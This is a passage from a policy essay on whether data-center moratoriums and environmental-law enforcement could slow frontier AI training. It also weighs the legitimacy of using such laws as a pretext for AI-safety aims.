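An estimate in hours is reasonable for a typical state but less reliable for one that developers particularly want. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* counts more than 12,000 MW of large projects, including data centers, waiting for grid connections in New York. That equals more than eleven campuses the size of New Carlisle. Developers almost certainly won't build all of it for AI, but if they did, New York's share would be far above 1 percent.

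The formula also treats all computing as equally important. A ban could remove 1 percent of the world's computing without affecting any frontier developer, or it could remove the one site that a developer needed for its next model.

### How developers could keep training

Most of the new rules apply to unbuilt sites. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) counts at least 100 localities that have approved moratoriums, but predicts that these will do little to slow projects already under way. Masley estimates that frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of no data-center block that has affected one of them. The NAACP's suit over the turbines at Colossus 2 comes closest, but it had not stopped any turbines by early November.

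A developer refused in one place can also go to another. Masley argues that training sites mostly need power and empty land, which the United States has plenty of, and that big AI companies tend to move on rather than fight. Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* similarly argues that if one state doesn't build data centers, another will. Jamison (2026), in *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America's Data Centers*, agrees that investment will shift between states after the November elections, but expects the shift to raise costs because developers will use worse locations and wait longer for electricity.

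Some training could move abroad. In 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a 1,000 MW site in Abu Dhabi. But sites abroad need American-designed chips, and US officials can block their export. According to SnipVote's *Billions in Data Center Deals Grind to Halt After Chip Curbs* (2026), a page of AI-written summaries of a Bloomberg story, export controls on Nvidia's most advanced chips have stalled billions of dollars' worth of data-center deals.

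A company that can't build anywhere still decides how to use the computers it has. If OpenAI's final training runs took about a twentieth of its computing in 2025, as its 2024 spending suggests, and inference took half, the company could triple those runs by cutting inference by a fifth:

5 percent + (50 percent × 0.2) = 15 percent

If a company took computing from serving customers to keep training, customers might get slower answers, higher prices or tighter limits, and the company would lose revenue that helps pay for training. It could take the computing from experiments instead, but researchers use experiments to find better training methods, so a company that kept doing this would get larger models but fewer new ideas. Cheaper inference would make the choice easier, and Schneier and Sanders note that Chinese developers such as Z.ai are finding ways to make frontier-class models smaller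 and cheaper to run.

Masley concludes that restrictions on new data centers mainly hurt the people who use AI. He argues that models would keep improving in the laboratories while the public had less chance to see what they can do, which he considers bad for safety.

New chips help too, though less than one might expect. On Epoch AI's trend, a company that replaced every chip in an existing building after two years could do about twice as much computing there with the same power. Without any restriction, the largest site would also grow. Fairwater's planned 2,263 MW in 2028 is 2.2 times New Carlisle's power in November 2026. Over two years the comparison is roughly:

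same power, better chips: about 2 times the computing

more power and better chips: 2.2 × 2 = about 4.4 times the computing

A freeze on the size of the largest sites would leave a developer with about half the computing power it could otherwise have had at one site, even if it bought the best chips available.

### Where delay could hurt

A developer refused permission at one site can move easily only if another site is available. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that the vacancy rate in the main US data-center markets fell to 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026, despite record construction. Local approvals now constrain the industry, along with power and fiber. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reports that up to half of the capacity due in 2026 could be late. The newsletter Big Technology attributes the expected delays largely to shortages of power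 and equipment, with political opposition a growing problem. When sites are this scarce, a developer that is refused permission can lose its place in the queue for a grid connection as well as the land.

Large sites take particularly long to replace. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a very large data center takes one to three years to build, and that Meta's Hyperion campus, planned at more than 1,500 MW, will take four to five. xAI built a smaller one in 122 days, but that was exceptional. A successful objection to one of the dozen or so frontier campuses could therefore delay its developer by many months, even if blocking many other data centers had no effect on frontier training.

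A developer would have strong financial reasons to avoid delay. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100 MW data center in the United States more than $500 million over its life, over 5 percent of its total value. A 1,000 MW campus might lose ten times as much. Delay is therefore a real penalty, but a developer could sensibly spend up to the amount at stake on lawyers, batteries or a site in a more cooperative town to avoid it.

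Restrictions in several states could also slow training more than their separate effects suggest, because each one removes a place developers could move to. Texas matters because OpenAI's Abilene site is there. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to freeze approvals for data centers seeking grid connections until the state finishes an audit, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments that now adopt restrictions before any developer has proposed a project, which leaves developers less time to secure vested rights.

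Even so, little of this would show up soon. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up*, count at least 17 outright bans on large data centers among the local measures that voters backed in November. They still expect a huge amount of capacity to open in 2027 and are uncertain only about 2028 and later. That fits Epoch AI's construction times. A building ban passed now would probably do almost nothing if the most dangerous models arrive within two years, but it could matter more if they arrive in the 2030s.

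### A halt across the whole country

A national moratorium would prevent companies from avoiding a state ban by building in another state, which is the easiest way around it. Sanders added export controls to his bill to make building abroad harder as well. Masley thinks state bans achieve almost nothing, but he names a national moratorium combined with export controls as the main way he could be wrong, and considers it "within the window of possibly good governance of AI".

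The effect would still have limits. The forum post *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* points out that existing data centers would keep running and companies would spend their money on research and on power plants for later. Its author guesses that a full year's freeze might delay frontier AI by "a matter of months". That corresponds to the last row in the table above, with progress at least half as sensitive as computing. Companies could also stockpile chips during the halt and install them quickly when it ended, so some of the delay would disappear within a year or two.

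A halt in one country would not slow Chinese developers directly, as the post also notes. The author asks what Sanders plans to do with the extra months, which would help only if they went to something like safety research or an international agreement. The bill at least makes the end of its halt depend on new AI laws.

Local campaigns could matter most by making a national halt possible. House Democrats called for one in November, so the idea is no longer confined to local politics. Masley fears instead that politicians who have banned some data centers will look tough on AI and feel no need to regulate the models, though he admits he is unsure. Neither outcome has had time to happen.

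### Rules that touch training more than inference

Rules on total energy, water and efficiency affect both kinds of work alike, because they depend on what the machines consume. Three other kinds of rule might affect training more.

Permit requirements for on-site power plants may affect training more than other data-center uses. A training site can be far from its users and from a strong grid connection, so its developer may depend more on gas turbines, as xAI did. But operators can also run chatbots on the same turbines, and they can keep training once they have the permits.

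Rules like the one in Texas, which make large users cut their demand in a grid emergency, would also tend to interrupt training first. An operator can pause a training run, but it may lose customers to a competitor if it keeps them waiting for answers. The delay to training would be small, however, since twenty hours of interruptions would add less than 1 percent to a 90-day run.

A cap on the power of any single site would slow frontier training the most. In the main phase of training, thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, which is much easier when they are close together. Inference is easy to divide among many buildings because each customer's question is independent. With current chips at 30 percent utilization, the cap would have to be about 32 MW to keep one site from completing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and officials would have to lower it every year as chips improved.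 A cap that low would also stop large sites used only for inference.

Developers would then have good reason to spread training over many smaller sites. Replacing a 1,000 MW campus would take 34 sites of 30 MW each, with fast connections between them and software that tolerates delays. Reinforcement learning would be easier to divide than the main training phase, since most of its energy goes into generating separate attempts. Dividing the work would make training slower and more expensive, but perhaps not enough to stop a company that already spends billions on it.

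It would also make training harder to watch. Masley thinks it is lucky for AI governance that frontier models need a few huge campuses that give off a lot of heat, because outsiders can find them. Epoch AI's researchers can count the cooling units at Abilene on a satellite image, but a 30 MW building looks much like any other data center of its size.

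## Is it legitimate to use environmental law for AI safety?

A measure can be lawful and effective and still be a misuse of public power. A decision's legitimacy depends on whether the people it goes against have good reason to accept it. A developer denied a permit because its turbines pollute has such a reason. But if an official denies the permit out of fear of the developer's model and hides that motive, neither the developer nor the public has a chance to dispute the real reason.

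People use the phrase "environmental law for AI safety" for several kinds of conduct that deserve different judgments:

| Case | Example | Is the environmental claim true? | Does the public know about the AI motive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest enforcement | A resident who fears AI sues over turbines that really lack a permit | Yes | Sometimes, but the court does not need to |
| Selective targeting | Inspectors check generators only at sites that train frontier models | Yes | Only if the agency publishes its criteria |
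| Hidden purpose | A water agency sets a stricter limit to slow training, and mentions only the aquifer | Only in part | No |
| False claims | A campaigner tells a council that a site will drain the aquifer, knowing that it won't | No | Sometimes |

### Real harms and valid laws

According to the podcast episode *Andy Masley on the data center backlash*, data centers cause noise and air pollution, and building large ones sometimes disrupts nearby water supplies. When the law is enforced honestly, such real harm is almost a complete defense against the charge of pretext, because someone living beside an unpermitted turbine breathes the same exhaust whether the plaintiff is worried about pollution or superintelligence.

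Real environmental harm is a weaker justification for selective targeting, because it explains why inspectors act against a training site but not why they ignore a bank's data center with the same generators. When an agency hides its purpose, the harm justifies only part of the measure. Suppose a developer asks for 1 million gallons of water a day, the aquifer can spare 600,000, and the agency allows 100,000 because it wants to stop the training. The shortage justifies cutting the first 400,000 gallons, but the agency has given no honest reason for cutting the other 500,000.

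In the undergraduate ethics essay *Do the environmental costs of AI data centers justify construction moratoria?*, Macdonald (2026) tests the environmental case for a moratorium on its own. He argues that a moratorium needs at least one of three justifications: the harm seriously worsens climate change or scarcity for other people, milder rules cannot fix it, or it will not fade as technology improves. He concludes that data centers meet none of these conditions. He notes that the United States responded to car pollution by requiring cleaner engines rather than banning cars.

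Macdonald relies heavily on data centers' small share of global energy and water use, which is weak evidence about the effect on a town with one stressed aquifer. But his method is useful. If the environmental harm would justify only requiring cleaner turbines, an official who stops construction altogether needs another reason and should state it.

Another defense is that a valid law remains valid whoever invokes it. In 1931 US prosecutors charged the Chicago gangster Al Capone with failing to pay income tax, because his murders, bribes and illegal alcohol sales were harder to prove. The law professors Richman and Stuntz call this a pretextual prosecution in *Al Capone's Revenge* (2005). Defendants in such cases complain that the government has singled them out. It answers that the lesser crime is still a crime, and it almost always wins.

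Richman and Stuntz use two cases to show what courts will and won't allow. In People v. Mantel (1976), the owners of a Times Square sex shop complained that New York was enforcing its building code against sex shops rather than uniformly, and the court rejected their claim. In People v. Kail (1986), police in Champaign, Illinois, had orders to arrest suspected prostitutes for any offense they could find. They arrested one woman for riding a bicycle without a bell, then found drugs when they searched her. The court overturned her drug conviction.

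The NAACP's case against xAI is much closer to the building-code example than to the bicycle-bell case, Kail, because the original complaint alleges potential emissions nearly seven times the permit threshold. Closing a training site over a missing label on a fuel tank would be more like Kail.

Richman and Stuntz also defend the selection of targets on practical grounds. Authorities cannot pursue every tax cheat, and by concentrating on people they already suspect of something worse, they save money and reduce the risk of serious injustice. This argument doesn't apply well to AI developers, because training a dangerous model is not generally a crime. An environmental agency could better justify inspecting the largest training sites on the grounds that they often have the most turbines, so an inspector with no opinion about AI might start there too. The agency would have more trouble explaining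 why it inspected a 30 MW training site and skipped a 300 MW streaming site with the same equipment.

The validity of a law can't excuse the other two kinds of conduct, because an official who writes a stricter rule still has to justify writing it, and a campaigner who lies to a council isn't enforcing a law.

### Mixed motives and available procedures

Many opponents of data centers openly give several reasons. Food & Water Watch's *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026) objects to the industry's effects on climate and water, and warns of lost jobs, social instability and corporate consolidation. AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) covers protecting constituents from AI harms as well as local rules on noise and water.

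It is unclear how much of the opposition to data centers is about AI. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, an online post, cites a finding that 75 percent of Americans oppose data centers in their area. Its author infers that physical effects are not the main objection, because data centers are now less popular than coal plants, which do far more harm to people nearby. A writer in UnHerd (2026) thinks many progressive opponents really object to industrial development of any kind.

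Masley reads the polls differently. When one survey let people write their own reasons for opposing data centers, very few mentioned anything like AI safety. This is more direct evidence than the comparison with coal plants, but it does not rule out anger about jobs or the power of technology companies as a motive.

Residents, campaign groups and officials can all have mixed motives without doing anything wrong, and a stricter rule can be legitimate even if some of its supporters also worry about AI. A hidden purpose is a problem because the undisclosed reason decides the outcome. The test for selective targeting is whether the agency would defend its choice of sites in public. A false statement about water is still false if the person making it sincerely fears AI.

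Campaigners often choose which reasons to emphasize. According to The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers*, local opponents are winning with arguments about water, land and electricity, rather than the national causes in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. An activist who follows their example and leaves out her fear of AI has not lied, provided she believes what she says about the water.

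*The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up* (Omaar, 2026) accuses the bill's sponsors of choosing a moratorium first and then collecting fears to support it. Even if they did, they put their reasons in the bill, where Omaar and other critics can answer them.

Supporters also argue that people are entitled to use whatever procedures they have. Marina Bolotnikova makes the related argument in a Vox essay that data centers have become a substitute target because people have no clear way to confront or regulate AI itself. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* quotes the headline: "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers."

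Residents can get a hearing on a turbine permit but not on a training run, and this lack of another procedure is a good defense of private citizens who enforce environmental law honestly. It also partly justifies campaign groups in choosing which site to sue over, since they have limited money and, unlike inspectors, no duty to treat every polluter equally. It is a weak excuse for a minister who hides an aim of slowing AI, because a minister can propose a law. False claims damage the procedure itself, because a council that believes them will make a worse decision about the water.

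Fighting over data centers may also suit the AI companies. Schneier and Sanders suspect that the companies can tolerate losing a significant fraction of their proposed sites, and that the fight distracts opponents from what the companies really want. US companies are spending about $750 billion on data centers this year, but the market for enterprise software alone is worth roughly twice that.

### The cost to accountability

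Richman and Stuntz accept that pretextual prosecution is usually fair to the defendant, but object that it leaves the public badly informed. A murder trial shows voters how the killer acted and whether the police did their jobs, while a tax conviction of the same person reveals almost none of this. Other criminals also learn the wrong lesson. Richman and Stuntz write that criminals learned from Capone's case to stay out of the newspapers and at least pretend to pay their taxes.

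Suppose a state closes a training site because officials fear the model, but cites only excess nitrogen oxide from the site's turbines. Voters do not learn whether the model was dangerous, who thought so or on what evidence, and other developers learn to buy better pollution controls.

Pretextual charges do little harm if people already know about the more serious wrong. In the 1960s, federal prosecutors took a former Capone gunman to court over 563 game birds in his freezer, 539 more than the law allowed. Richman and Stuntz think such cases may have done society no harm, since the public had plenty of other information about the Mafia. But when the Justice Department charged terrorism suspects with immigration offenses and other lesser crimes after the September 11 attacks, it had trouble showing that it had caught terrorists, because no court had examined that claim.

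AI is closer to the terrorism cases, because much of the evidence about a new model is inside the company that trained it. The comparison with Capone also makes officials who would use environmental law this way look more justified than they are. Capone's prosecutors were after him for murder and bribery, which legislatures had already made crimes, but Congress has made no such judgment about training frontier models. Prison also removed Capone from his business, whereas a developer can pay a fine, fix its turbines and continue training.

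Honest enforcement largely avoids this problem because the court decides the dispute described in the complaint and the public can follow it. An agency that selects targets can reduce the problem by publishing its criteria, but doing so would defeat a hidden purpose. Immanuel Kant proposed a similar test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), arguing that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if it could succeed only in secret. False claims also fail this test because they work only while people believe them.

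Someone who expects an AI catastrophe might answer that preventing it matters more than candor. Richman and Stuntz themselves would not abandon pretextual charges against terrorists, because there may be no realistic alternative. But if an official acts secretly on a mistaken belief about AI, people who know better cannot correct it, and high stakes make such mistakes more serious. The likely benefit also matters, since a deception that delayed AI progress by a few hours would be hard to defend even to someone who accepts the argument in principle.

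Richman and Stuntz find that local prosecutors use pretexts less than federal prosecutors do, partly because voters hold local prosecutors responsible for violent crime and the FBI publishes the crime figures. An official who blocks a data center to prevent a catastrophe faces no comparable check, because if no catastrophe follows, voters cannot tell whether the official prevented one or was wrong about the danger.

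### Who should judge a model?

A water agency's hydrologists can estimate how fast rain refills an aquifer, but they have no special knowledge of whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon. This does not matter when regulators enforce environmental law for environmental reasons, because a judge can decide whether a turbine needs a permit without forming any view about AI.

Selective targeting requires someone to decide which developers are dangerous enough to inspect. If the agency hides its purpose, it decides this alone, and the developer has no chance to show that its model is safe. A false claim causes a different problem by misleading the hydrologists about water, the subject they do understand.

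Agencies often decide questions outside their expertise by asking another agency. An environmental regulator that knows little about AI could ask a government AI institute to test a model. But it would have to disclose why it was asking, and it would need a law that made the answer relevant. Hiding its reasons would therefore make its lack of expertise much harder to fix.

Nat Purser, a policy advocate, argues in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that Congress should instead give an AI safety institute the power to test frontier models and require evaluations. That would leave the decision to people qualified to make it. Supporters of a moratorium could reply that Congress might not do this, and that training continues in the meantime.

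### Trust in environmental law

Environmental agencies rely on trust because few people can check an aquifer themselves. If an agency is caught inventing a water shortage to stop an AI model, farmers may ignore its next warning, even if their wells really are running dry. Richman and Stuntz describe the same imbalance among prosecutors, where the individual prosecutor gets credit for the conviction while the wider system later loses credibility.

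This prediction is plausible, but data-center disputes so far offer little evidence that agencies lose trust this way. False claims and hidden purposes pose the greatest risk to trust. Selective targeting could also make inspections look political, particularly if every company inspected had criticized the government. Honest enforcement may strengthen trust, since residents will eventually stop trusting air-pollution law if a powerful company can ignore it.

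A false claim can also be an honest mistake. Brookings reports that estimates of data centers' effects vary greatly because companies withhold much of the data. A resident who repeats an exaggerated figure may have had no better one, and developers could reduce such mistakes by publishing their water and energy use.

Environmentalists have another reason to be careful. If a state made it easier to refuse a data center on weak evidence, opponents of wind farms and transmission lines might ask it to apply the same standard to those projects. Purser sees the campaign against data centers as part of a wider resistance to construction that has also made housing scarce and obstructed clean energy.

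### Compliant operators

An operator can obey every environmental rule and still train a dangerous model. Honest enforcement is still sound environmental policy because it gives the neighbors cleaner air, but it shouldn't be presented as protection from AI. Selective targeting has the same limit, because an operator whose generators pass inspection can keep training the model.

Officials who hide their purpose are in a more awkward position. Suppose the water agency says it objects only to groundwater use, and the developer switches to air cooling. The agency must then either accept the site or find another objection. If it next objects to noise, and then to traffic, the developer will reasonably suspect that no design would satisfy the agency.

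Campaigners who rely on false claims about water will lose that argument if the developer proves that the aquifer is full, and they still won't have made their case about AI. When they do make it, listeners may doubt them.

### The debate among AI safety advocates

Some people in the AI safety movement want an alliance with opponents of data centers. On online forums, one writer has proposed working with climate groups, which already have public reach and experience in getting laws passed. That way, voters might support limits on large training runs for climate reasons without first believing that AI could become enormously powerful. Another writer would tolerate parts of a data center ban if it also barred companies from releasing untested models in the county. The clause might not survive in court, but it would make people think about what an untested model is.

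Other forum users have raised practical objections. AI companies can answer a climate argument by promising that advanced AI will speed up clean energy. An alliance with the climate movement might also turn AI safety into a partisan issue. And moving a data center to the next state may satisfy its neighbors without addressing the fears of people worried about the model itself.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a broader movement after a violent attack that AI safety groups condemned. It suggests that the movement raised the alarm before it had built a coalition to turn public anger into political action. Lawful campaigns against data centers could give some of that anger an outlet, but a coalition can do that without environmental pretexts.

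PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful models, gives an example of how such an alliance might work. Its page *Environmental impact of AI* encourages supporters to talk with climate activists about shared concerns and organize joint protests at data centers. PauseAI is open about its interest in stopping AI.

Some of its numbers are poor. The page refers to data centers that emit "billions of tons of carbon dioxide", without giving a period. US data centers used about 176 million megawatt-hours of electricity in 2023. At 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the calculation is:

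176 million × 0.4 = about 70 million tonnes

Worldwide emissions are higher and have grown since, but a yearly total in the billions is implausible. PauseAI also writes that training one model can use more electricity than 100 American homes use in a year. A hundred homes use about 1 GWh, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is roughly 300 times that. Since one figure seems much too high and the other is far too low for a recent frontier model, the page looks careless or out of date rather than deliberately misleading.

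The programmer Willison (2025) predicted that some people would defend misleading claims about AI's environmental impact to discourage the use of AI. Masley knows of no AI safety group that does this, and nobody senior in the movement has asked him to stop correcting the statistics. He is describing his own circle, so he may have missed examples elsewhere.

Masley has several reasons for wanting the AI safety movement to stay honest. Its advocates already ask the public to believe something that sounds like science fiction, and people who catch them exaggerating about water will have less reason to believe them about extinction. Bad statistics would also attract supporters who don't check claims. Finally, he thinks environmental exaggeration encourages people to see AI as wasteful and useless, which makes it harder to imagine it being powerful and dangerous.

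Masley compares the situation to the 1930s, when a physicist who learned of the neutron might have foreseen nuclear weapons without knowing how countries would behave once they had them. In his view, tricking people into believing one theory of the danger would have made society slower to adjust when the facts became clearer. He admits he may be biased, because he would like his views on data centers and AI risk to fit together.

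His argument is persuasive against false claims and nearly as persuasive against hidden purposes, since both depend on the audience not knowing something. It is not an objection to a lawsuit over a turbine that really lacks a permit, or to alliances in which each group vouches only for what it believes.

*Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* warns that even an open alliance could backfire. It argues that most people would see a construction ban as an environmental measure, whatever its sponsors said. Opponents could then dismiss later proposals to regulate computing power as left-wing environmentalism in disguise. But Spotlight PA (2026) finds that the fight over data centers does not yet follow the usual party lines, so this may not happen.

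A reader who replied to Purser's article was more hopeful, suggesting that a bill that takes people's worries about jobs and the environment seriously might also get them to listen to worries about advanced AI. The reader compared this to the campaign for more housing, in which libertarians and socialists support the same reforms for different reasons and neither group has to pretend to share the other's beliefs.
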